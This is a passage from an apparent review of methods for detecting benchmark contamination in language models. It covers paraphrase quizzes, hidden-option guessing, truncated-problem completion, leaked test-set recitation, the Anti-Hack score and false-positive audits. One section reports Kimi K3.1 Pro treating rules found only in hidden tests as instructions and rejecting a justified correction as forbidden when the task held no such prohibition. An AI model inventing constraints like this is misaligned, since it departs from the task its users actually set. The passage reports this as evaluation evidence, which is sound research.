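Golchin and Surdeanu also ran the quiz on the seven datasets from their earlier work. On the XSum test split, GPT-4 picked 95% of the originals, while guided completion produced exact or near-exact matches for 7%. On the WNLI validation split, GPT-4 picked 50.7% of the originals, and guided completion matched 15.5%. GPT-4's best position for WNLI was A, which it had also chosen on 9.9% of the questions in the Bias Detector Quiz. Adjusting for this gives a minimum estimate of 45.3%. On IMDB and Yelp, the quiz gave at least 80%, while guided completion produced no matches.

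For two other benchmarks, the quiz's estimates can be compared with the results of OpenAI's own search of GPT-4's training data for matching strings. OpenAI reported overlap of about 25% for HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and 21% for DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic. The quiz's maximum estimates were 57% and 44%. Golchin and Surdeanu conclude that the quiz detects contamination that the search missed. They may be right, since string matching misses many copies, but the quiz's estimates would also be higher if GPT-4 often chose originals it had never seen.

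### Whether GPT-4 would choose the original anyway

It might for two reasons. One is that human writing often sounds more natural than a machine's rewording. In the *Bromwell High* review, the original sentence has the programme running "at the same time as" others about school life, while one of the reworded versions begins "It broadcast concurrently with some other programs". A reader who had never seen the review could guess which one a person wrote.

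People do not generally find these choices easy. When Duarte and colleagues gave ten people part of the DE-COP quiz, they picked the original 34% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and did better on the recent books than on the older ones. But some of them were not native English speakers, and a model may notice patterns that people miss. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) used DE-COP to test OpenAI models on technical books. It found that more capable models tend to prefer human text to machine paraphrases even when the text is new to them, so a high score is weak evidence of contamination without a baseline from unseen text.

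The 0% condition provides such a baseline for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Both models rarely picked the unseen originals, so a preference for human wording cannot explain most of their high scores on planted items. But Golchin and Surdeanu did not run this condition on GPT-4, the more capable model, which produced the most striking results. AuTexTification is also a weak test of the objection because some of its original texts are machine-written.

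The other reason is that GPT-4 both wrote the alternatives and took the quiz. If it can tell its own phrasing from other text, it can find the original by elimination. Duarte and colleagues found signs of such an effect in Claude 2.1. They measured how well its quiz results separated suspect books from recent ones by AUC, the probability that a random suspect book scores higher than a random recent one. The AUC was 0.948 when an earlier Claude model wrote the paraphrases and 0.884 when ChatGPT wrote them. This shows that the choice of paraphrasing model matters, but not that Claude picked out more originals it had never seen, because in each comparison the same model paraphrased both the suspect and the recent books.

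The AG News results cannot rule out this explanation. A model that recognised its own phrasing would choose E when it had written all four texts, and B when B was the only text it had not written. GPT-4 did this, but a model that had memorised the items would do the same. GPT-4's scores ranged from 51% on WNLI to 95% on XSum. A general preference for human text would not obviously produce such a wide range, but WNLI items are short and leave little room for rewording, so they may contain fewer clues. Giving GPT-4 the quiz on human-written items published after its training ended would settle the question.

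### Guessing a hidden wrong answer

*Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes another test, Testset Slot Guessing (TS-Guessing), which doesn't use reworded text. In its main version, the model sees a multiple-choice question, the correct answer and all but one of the wrong options, and has to fill in the missing wrong option.

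Deng and colleagues hid a wrong option because a model can often work out the right one. If a question asks for the capital of France, a model that knows geography will answer "Paris" whether or not it has seen the question. The wrong options are harder to infer because the question writer usually had many to choose from. They also removed questions whose wrong options would be easy to infer, such as those with yes-or-no answers or mathematical symbols, and those in which two options had a ROUGE-L score above 0.65.

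The table shows how often four models reproduced the hidden option exactly. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, WinoGrande tests whether they can tell what a pronoun refers to, OpenbookQA covers elementary science, and PIQA covers everyday physical reasoning.

| Benchmark | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52% | 57% | 0% | 1% |
| TruthfulQA | 12% | 10% | 2% | 15% |
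| WinoGrande | 9% | 12% | 1% | 3% |
| OpenbookQA | 1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| PIQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On MMLU, GPT-4 did only slightly better than ChatGPT, although it was a much stronger model, which suggests that the task does not depend mainly on reasoning ability. The low scores are harder to interpret, because a model may score near zero if it misunderstands the task. Deng and colleagues report that most of the other open models they tried gave the correct answer however they phrased the instruction.

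Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, after which it reproduced the hidden text almost 100% of the time. This shows that the test responds to heavy exposure, but not how often a model would succeed without exposure. Some wrong options are easier to guess than Deng and colleagues suggest. One of their example questions asks which option is *not* a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The correct answer is China, and ChatGPT filled in the hidden wrong option, "Drug traffickers". Every wrong option must be a nonstate actor that does threaten the country, and drug traffickers are one of the more obvious candidates.

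In the other version of TS-Guessing, the model has to restore a key word removed from the question, such as "fortune" in "Where did fortune cookies originate?" On TruthfulQA, GPT-4 restored 17% of the words and Claude 2 restored 23%. When Deng and colleagues added the web address that the benchmark gives as the source of each item, the rates rose to 29% and 37%. The addresses may have helped the models recall the items, but some may have revealed the missing word, since the address of an encyclopedia article often contains its subject.

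Success at guessing wrong options was only loosely related to success at answering the questions. For GPT-4, the rank correlation between the ROUGE-L of its guess and its performance on the question was 0.28 on MMLU and −0.16 on TruthfulQA. The positive correlation on MMLU is not evidence that contamination raised the model's score, since a model that knows a subject well may be better both at answering questions and at thinking of plausible wrong answers.

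### TS-Guessing on newer models

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* repeated the test on 513 MMLU questions with six newer models. The models reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14% of cases on average, and none exceeded 21%. GPT-4o reproduced it in 16% of cases, far below the 57% that Deng and colleagues found for GPT-4. The two results do not contradict each other, because the models and question samples differ, but the rate on MMLU is evidently not consistently high for OpenAI's models.

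The paper's headline figure is much higher, with an average of 72.5% of questions flagged as memorised. This comes from a loose rule, which flags a question if the model's guess shares at least half its words with the hidden option, or if the model restores one missing word in the question. A competent reader can often restore the missing word from context, and the paper does not test the rule on questions that the models cannot have seen.

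DeepSeek-R1's results suggest a problem with the scoring. The model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had the highest rate of partial matches, at 77%, but no exact matches on either task. The paper interprets this as a form of memorisation that keeps concepts but not wording. A simpler explanation is that the scoring included the model's long reasoning, which would share many words with the hidden option but never match it exactly. The model's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions in the same paper was 29%, close to guessing, which also suggests that its answers were misread.

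In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) did run TS-Guessing on unseen questions. They generated multiple-choice questions on machine learning and finance from textbooks and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models still guessed a small share of the hidden options correctly, probably because some sets of options follow a pattern. A correct guess therefore does not prove that the model had seen the question.

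The three models did much better on older benchmarks, including the machine learning questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Islam and colleagues suggest that the models saw these benchmarks in pretraining. Gemini and Claude had also helped to create the new questions, which should have made the hidden options easier for them to guess, so the low rates on those questions strengthen this explanation. But Islam and colleagues, unlike Deng and colleagues, kept questions with numerical and mathematical options, and a model that sees 10%, 20% and 30% can guess 40% without having seen the question before. If the older benchmarks contain more options of this kind, they would produce more correct guesses even without contamination.

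## Letting a model continue without naming the dataset

Guided completion and the Data Contamination Quiz both rely on the dataset's name. A simpler test is to give the model raw benchmark text and let it continue. This suits base models, which have learned only to continue text.

### Finishing a truncated problem

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a mathematics problem and compared the continuation with the real ending. The prompt contained no instruction or chat template (the markers that present text as a turn in a conversation). The models always generated the most likely next token.

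The main models tested were Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for comparison. One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, is to find how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, worked through it and reached the correct answer, 7. Llama continued with a different question, about divisors.

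The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, and Llama reproduced the ending exactly. AMC and AIME are American school competitions.

| Benchmark (problems) | Qwen, from 40% | Qwen, from 60% | Qwen, from 80% | Llama, from 60% | Llama, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 39.2% | 54.6% | 65.8% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
| AMC (83) | 36.1% | 42.2% | 55.4% | 0% | 4.8% |
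| AIME 2024 (30) | 16.7% | 20.0% | 56.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Minerva Math (272) | 0% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0% | 2.2% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, so the model cannot have seen the 2025 problems, which provide the baseline that Golchin and Surdeanu's completion test lacked. Given 60% of a problem's text, Qwen completed the rest for more than half of the MATH-500 problems and none of the 2025 ones. Llama's low completion rate on MATH-500 suggests that the endings are not easy to guess, although Llama is also weaker at mathematics.

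The results from prompts containing the first 80% of a problem are weaker evidence, because both models finished some of the 2025 problems from that much text. Little text remains to be completed, and competition problems often end in stock phrases, such as a request for the value of m + n.

Age alone does not explain the pattern, because Minerva Math dates from 2022 and Qwen still finished almost none of its problems. Either the problems were not in the training data or the model did not memorise them, and the test does not show which.

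### Correct answers to incomplete problems

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 72.2% when given the whole problem. They treat this as a further sign of contamination, because nobody can solve a problem without knowing what it asks.

But the model may recall only the question and then solve it normally, as it appeared to do with 2²⁴. If it solved the exactly restored problems at its usual rate, they would account for about 39 of the 53.6 points (0.546 × 0.722). The rest could come from nearly exact restorations, easier problems or recalled answers.

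The comparison with Llama is less useful here than it looks, because Llama did badly in this format even when it had the whole question. It answered 2.4% of the truncated problems correctly and 1.6% of the complete ones. The instruction-tuned version answered 43.6% of the complete problems correctly and 15.0% of those cut at 60%.

AIME 2024 shows that a model can memorise questions without getting much benefit from them. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the wording of 17 of the 30 problems. But it solved only four when given the full text, compared with five on AIME 2025. It also got four AIME 2024 answers right when given 80%, 60% or 40% of the text, so it had probably memorised a few answers. Single runs on 30 problems are noisy, so these scores don't rule out an effect from exposure. Averaged over 16 attempts per problem, its accuracy was 18.3% on AIME 2024 and 6.9% on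 AIME 2025, though the two competitions may also differ in difficulty.

Post-training can hide memorisation from this test. The base version of Qwen3-14B, a later model, finished 43.6% of MATH-500 problems from 60% of the text, while the post-trained version finished 7.4%. On AMC, the rate fell from 48.2% to zero. Yet both versions solved 74.0% of the complete MATH-500 problems. The post-trained model may still have remembered the text but tried to answer the fragment instead of continuing it, because it had learned to respond to messages. A low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that a post-trained model was not trained on the benchmark.

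### Why this mattered for reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues ran these tests to explain an unexpected result in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Earlier studies had found that Qwen's scores on MATH-500 rose even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while Llama gained little or nothing. Other studies had reported large gains for Qwen with little or no supervision. If these gains reflected better reasoning, a model could apparently learn mathematics without being told which answers were right.

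One possible explanation was that Qwen is strong enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training. The other was that it had memorised the benchmark, and training only helped it recall what it had memorised. To test which was right, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a benchmark of randomly generated arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps. Qwen cannot have memorised these problems, but if the first explanation is right, it should still benefit from random rewards on them.

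The answers often run to many decimal places, so the model would almost never have earned a reward that required an exact answer. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. If the model's answer is a, the correct answer is b and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1).

An answer of 200.5 when the correct value is 200 earns about 0.75. An answer that is far off earns nothing.

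They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, in separate runs for five-step and ten-step expressions. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and did not reliably improve the model. With inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, performance collapsed.

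Wu and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to limits in the training algorithm, GRPO. In their example, the limits are 20% above and below a token's previous probability. When the probability passes either limit, random rewards push it back on average, so a token at 0.5 stays roughly between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. Random rewards therefore make likely tokens even more likely. Before this training, Qwen already gave the numbers in its MATH-500 answers a high probability, while its probabilities on ten-step arithmetic varied much more.

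This account does not require contamination, because a model can also be confident about a problem that is easy for it. Besides being newer, RandomCalculation consists of long decimal calculations, while MATH-500 problems are stated in words and require mathematical reasoning. Repeating the random-reward experiment on new competition problems would be a cleaner test.

A simpler explanation for part of the gain on MATH-500 is that training also gets the model used to the chat template. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it, and getting used to the template could recover much of this difference. Wu and colleagues note that the apparent gains mostly bring the model back to its score without the template. They interpret this as recall, but the template also lowered the model's score on Minerva Math, from 14.7% to 9.2%, where they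 found almost no memorisation.

Under either explanation, a gain for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a training method improves reasoning, so researchers need to test such methods on newer problems and other models.

### Writing out other items from the test set

A truncated problem always gives the model something to work from. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by looking for test items that are not in the prompt at all.

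Qin and colleagues started with an ordinary few-shot prompt of several solved examples followed by one test question. Evaluation software normally cuts the output off after the answer. They disabled this cutoff and the model's own stop signal, so the model kept writing until it reached a length limit. A base model will continue with more questions in the same format. Qin and colleagues checked whether these matched other items in the benchmark's test set, excluding the question and examples in the prompt.

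An item counts as leaked only if the model writes the complete question, all the answer options or other accompanying text, and the reference answer together. Capitals and spacing may differ, but paraphrases do not count. For the Python problems in HumanEval, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just a different program that works.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced the clearest examples. After solving HumanEval problem 66, it wrote out problems 67 to 70 with their solutions, including the misspelling "examble" in problem 67. After a question from OpenBookQA, it wrote 15 more in the order of the test set, and 14 of them matched completely.

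This is stronger evidence than the completion of a half-given item. The beginning of a problem restricts how it can end, so a capable model may guess a short ending. Here the model has to produce the topic, the wording, the arbitrary wrong options and the answer, with nothing from the item to guide it. A model that had seen the items separately in blogs and papers would also be unlikely to write them in the dataset's order, so this one probably trained on a copy of the test set or a long extract from it. Because the match includes the answer, the result meets even the narrower definition of contamination, which a completed question alone does not.

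Qin and colleagues tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the share of items that leaked for eight of them.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
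| MMLU | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The WinoGrande figures are not evidence of contamination. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one can write the other. Qin and colleagues point this out. A similar problem may affect DROP, where the four models reproduced between 1.9% and 3.3% of items. DROP asks several questions about each passage, so the prompt may already contain another item's passage, and some of the questions about it are easy to guess.

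A rate of zero does not mean that the training data were clean either, as Qin and colleagues also say. ERNIE wrote out 2.0% of the MATH-500 problems in full, but never with a matching answer. MATH-500 is also a selection from a test set of 5,000 problems. A model that had memorised the full set in its original order would mostly continue with problems outside the selection, which would not count.

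Differences between benchmarks are also hard to interpret because the settings varied. The models could write up to 4,096 tokens after each GPQA question but only 256 after each MMLU question, which is enough for only a few more items. On HumanEval, each model had four attempts per problem instead of one. Comparisons between models on the same benchmark are more reliable because the settings were the same.

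### The Anti-Hack score

To estimate how much a benchmark score relies on leaked items, Qin and colleagues run the benchmark in the normal way and then mark every leaked item wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. If a benchmark has N items, cᵢ is 1 if the model solved item i and 0 if not, and lᵢ is 1 if the item leaked and 0 if not, then

Anti-Hack = Σ cᵢ(1 − lᵢ) / N.

The Anti-Hack score keeps the total N as its denominator, so it cannot exceed the share of items that did not leak. ERNIE reproduced 158 of the 164 HumanEval problems, so it could score at most 6/164, or 3.66%. Its ordinary score was 100%, so it solved the remaining six and reached that maximum.

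The drop from 100% to 3.66% is calculated as if the model would have failed every detected item without exposure, but it might have solved many of them unaided. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much contamination raised the score. If the test detected every leaked item, the Anti-Hack score is a lower bound on what the model would have scored without exposure. If other leaked items went undetected and also raised the score, the score without exposure could be lower still.

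On OpenBookQA, this floor can be far below a model's real ability. ERNIE's score falls from 98.6% to 14.2%, but DeepSeek scored 95.8% without reproducing any items, so a model of this strength evidently does not need to memorise OpenBookQA to do well on it.

The published figures also allow a more informative comparison, between ERNIE's accuracy on the items it reproduced and its accuracy on the rest.

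| Benchmark | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86–87% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

On OpenBookQA, the two accuracies are almost the same. On GPQA, ERNIE solved 118 of the 155 leaked questions and 147 of the other 293. Its 50% accuracy on those 293 is close to the other three models' overall scores (47.5% to 50.9%), so leaked questions may account for its lead on this benchmark. But the leaked questions may have been easier, and a causal estimate needs a different method. ERNIE also missed 37 questions whose answers it had written out correctly in another context, so memorising a question and its answer doesn't guarantee a correct response.

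The Anti-Hack score also depends heavily on what counts as a match. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with stricter tests and some different reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the questions but included the HumanEval+ solution for only 6.1% of them. Its Anti-Hack score on HumanEval+ is therefore 78.7% if a match requires the solution and 1.2% if the question alone is enough.

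Averaged over all 20 benchmarks, ERNIE has the highest ordinary score of the four models, at 85.2%, and the lowest Anti-Hack score, at 68.6%. MiMo falls from 80.0% to 75.0%, while Hy3 and DeepSeek lose only 1.3 and 1.5 points. More than a third of these last two losses comes from WinoGrande, whose matches Qin and colleagues discount. The reversal shows that ERNIE's lead is unreliable. It doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest model, because the Anti-Hack score penalises a model for reciting an item even if it could have solved it.

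### Recall of fixes and hidden tests in coding benchmarks

Post-trained models are less likely to recite test items when given raw text, so auditors usually ask for the items more directly. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question other models in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests, and had 15 turns to get the same information from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. It could adapt its questions to the answers and write the opening words of the model's reply. One judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

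All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but OpenAI does not report how many tasks were affected. The examples also differ in strength as evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment and the lines below it word for word, but those lines were in the public software until the fix deleted them. This shows that the model had seen the software, but not necessarily the fix. GPT-5.2 recalled the two lines that another fix had added, including a check for a missing password that GPT-5 had not mentioned. But it put them too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username in a second place.

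The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix from it, so persistent questioning alone is less likely to explain the results. OpenAI's evidence on scores is more limited. It first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, partly because their tests required details missing from their descriptions.

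Such hidden requirements can also reveal exposure without a prompt that asks for a known text. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives a model tasks to carry out on a computer's command line, then checks the results with tests the model cannot see. If the model treats a rule found only in those tests as one of its instructions, it may have learned the rule in training. Qin and colleagues describe a November 2026 report in which Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research found this in 23.3% of attempts by Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and in none by its predecessor, Kimi K3. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept following the rule.

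Qin and colleagues repeated the test with Kimi K3.1 Pro in two ways. In one, the model worked on the tasks as usual. In the other, they wrote the beginning of its reasoning so that it would go on to list its instructions. They then used a judge model to look for rules that were in the hidden tests but not in the task.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 |
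| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 |

One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and does not specify any vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Choirs have conventional ranges, so a model with musical knowledge could guess something close, and the request itself may encourage it to invent instructions. The cases that arose during ordinary work are more convincing. In a task on measuring radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro had a physical reason to think an extra correction was needed, but rejected it as forbidden by the instructions. The task contained no such prohibition, and the hidden test accepted the result.

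Qin and colleagues treat these results as evidence about post-training. Published descriptions of the two models fit this reading. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model has the same base and received substantially more reinforcement learning. If both models had learned the rules in pretraining, K3 should have been able to recall them too. But post-training can also change how readily a model reproduces what it has memorised, as it did with Qwen3. The new training may have exposed K3.1 Pro to the hidden tests or made it more likely to use what it had already learned.

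## How often prompt tests are wrong

A prompt test gives a false positive when it flags an item that was not in the model's training data, and a false negative when it misses one that was. Measuring false positives requires items that the model cannot have been trained on, such as items released after its training ended. Measuring false negatives requires a model with public training data, or one that researchers have contaminated on purpose.

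### False alarms on short endings

Anand audited the completion test that Wu and colleagues had used on Qwen2.5, cutting each MATH-500 problem at the same points (40%, 60% and 80%). Anand tested seven open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, two Qwen3 models, Olmo 3, and two R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math on the output of its own reasoning model. Anand flagged a problem if the model's continuation scored at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L against the real ending, and recorded exact matches separately.

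Whether a problem was flagged depended heavily on how many words were left to complete. The table shows the share of problems that the ROUGE-L rule flagged when the models had 60% of the text.

| Words left | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5% | 15.7% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| 9–14 | 162 | 22.8% | 9.9% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
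| 15–24 | 105 | 16.2% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anand cut each continuation to the length of the real ending. When two texts have the same length, ROUGE-L is the share of words that match in order. A four-word ending therefore needs three correct words to be flagged, while a 28-word ending needs 21. Across the seven models, 49% to 73% of flags came from endings of eight words or fewer.

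Ending length also affects comparisons between benchmarks. At the 60% cut, the median ending has 11 words in MATH-500 and 22 in Minerva Math, where the rule flagged only 0.4% to 3.3% of problems. Some of the difference in flag rates between the two benchmarks may therefore come from problem length rather than from what the models memorised.

Anand used the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 as true negatives. No model completed any of them exactly when given 40% or 60% of the text. At 60%, the ROUGE-L rule wrongly flagged 2.1% of the 420 combinations of model and problem, and 6.7% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At 80%, it flagged 13.1% of the combinations, and exact match flagged 8.6%.

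A model can sometimes complete the text of an AIME problem it has never seen. AIME answers are always whole numbers, so when the result is a fraction, the problem usually defines it as m/n in lowest terms and ends with "Find m+n". If the prompt contains 80% of the text, this ending may be the only part missing, and a model that knows the competition can supply it.

Some of the AIME 2025 matches may reflect real exposure, because Qwen3 and Olmo 3 came out after that contest, and similar versions of several problems were online before it. AIME 2026 took place after all seven models were released. On its 30 problems, exact match still flagged 6.2% of the combinations at 80%, and every model had at least one match.

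Given 80% of the text, Olmo 3 exactly completed 11.0% of MATH-500 and 11.7% of the AIME problems, so its MATH-500 result is no evidence of memorisation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 25.4% and 13.3%, so guesswork could also explain much of its MATH-500 result. Wu and colleagues' main result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is much less likely to be guesswork because it counts only exact matches from 60% of the text.

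The true false positive rate could still be above zero. Anand's 95% interval for the pooled rate reaches 0.9% and is probably too narrow, because the 420 combinations involve only 60 problems and several related models. For any single model, zero matches in 60 problems is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. AIME may also be a poor stand-in for MATH-500. *Excess Separability* points out that items published after a model's training differ from older ones in topic and vocabulary, and that most benchmarks have no closely matched set of unseen items.

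### Stock phrases explain few of the flags

Anand expected common phrases to explain many of the flags. "Express your answer as a common fraction", for example, occurs 6,519 times in the training corpus of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Before the main experiment, Anand registered a prediction that at least 30% of the flags would disappear after a correction for shared phrasing. The correction compares each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length, and keeps a flag only if the continuation matches its own problem's ending better than it matches 99% of the others.

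The correction removed only 21% of the 384 flags, so the prediction failed. Anand concludes that most short endings are predictable from the particular problem, for instance because the last words restate a quantity the problem already defined.

This conclusion needs some care because 186 of the flags came from the two Qwen2.5 models, and some of these probably reflect real memorisation, which a correction for phrasing should not remove. But Olmo 3's flag rate also fell only slightly after the correction, from 8.0% to 6.0%, so Anand's explanation is plausible for the other models.

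### Telling memory from predictability

The most direct way to test whether a model needed to see a text to complete it is to remove the text and retrain the model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, using models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and looked for documents where the model, given the first 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted these 50-token sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

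The new models could still complete some sequences mainly because the deletion was incomplete. Liu and colleagues searched the data for a random sample of these sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. When they deleted any passage that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the share of sequences that the models could still complete fell to about 1%. Much of what remained was simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the texts a model can complete are software licences and other boilerplate, which circulate in many slightly different versions.

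A contamination test is right when it detects a near-duplicate of a test item together with its answer, so the 40% is not a false-positive rate for these tests. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) objects to Liu and colleagues' conclusions on similar grounds, because it treats near-duplicates as part of the training data.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can complete a text that was not in its training data in exactly that form. They fine-tuned models on many altered copies of a recent text, with about half the tokens replaced by random ones, and even a model with 0.5 billion parameters then reproduced the original exactly. A developer could in principle contaminate a model this way without an n-gram check detecting it, but a completion test could detect it.

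Retraining a large model for every suspicious text is impractical, so Cooper and colleagues instead compare text from the training data with similar text that the model cannot have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. When the model had to write the next 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. Prediction alone would therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation (1.84/7.54). When the model had to write 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% comes from a single passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

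For models that reveal their token probabilities, Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. The score of a passage is the probability that the model assigns to the real continuation. If there are N unseen passages, the p-value for a suspect passage is

p = (1 + number of unseen passages with at least the same score) / (N + 1).

With 99 unseen passages, a suspect passage that outscores all of them has a p-value of 0.01. The number of unseen passages limits how strong the evidence can be. The 30 problems of AIME 2026, for example, cannot give a p-value below 1/31, or about 0.032. The error rate applies to each item separately, so a test at the 5% level would flag about 25 items in a clean benchmark of 500.

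This comparison guards against any prompt that makes a text easy to produce. In an earlier method, researchers looked for a short prompt that would make a model write a given sentence, and treated success as a sign of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to write the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But it also got the model to write a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

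*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a check that needs no unseen text. The check divides the probability of an ending after its real beginning by its average probability after other beginnings drawn at random from the training data. "John Doe" is a likely ending for "The murder was committed by", but it is also likely after many other beginnings, so the ratio is low. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that would count as memorised under the usual rule failed this stricter test.

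Their ratio removes generic endings, but not endings that restate a quantity defined earlier in the problem, which Anand found most often. Such an ending is likely after its own problem and unlikely after any other, so the ratio is high even if the model has memorised nothing.

### Other model families as a control

Anand addresses this by giving the same item to other models. If an ending is predictable from the problem, models from other families should often predict it too. Anand therefore keeps a flag only if the model's own ROUGE-L is at least 0.75 and the median for models from other families is below 0.5. The table shows the share of MATH-500 flagged before and after this calibration.

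| Model | Before, from 40% | Before, from 60% | Before, from 80% | After, from 40% | After, from 60% | After, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.0% | 22.6% | 35.8% | 9.8% | 11.4% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 7.4% | 14.6% | 24.6% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.8% | 9.8% | 19.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 9.4% | 21.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
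| Olmo 3 7B | 2.4% | 8.0% | 18.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The calibration removes most flags for every model except Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which keeps about half of them at 60%. Its rate before calibration nearly triples as the prompt gets longer, but its rate afterwards hardly changes, as expected if the extra flags come from easier endings. The remaining 10% to 12% are good evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised something that the other families did not.

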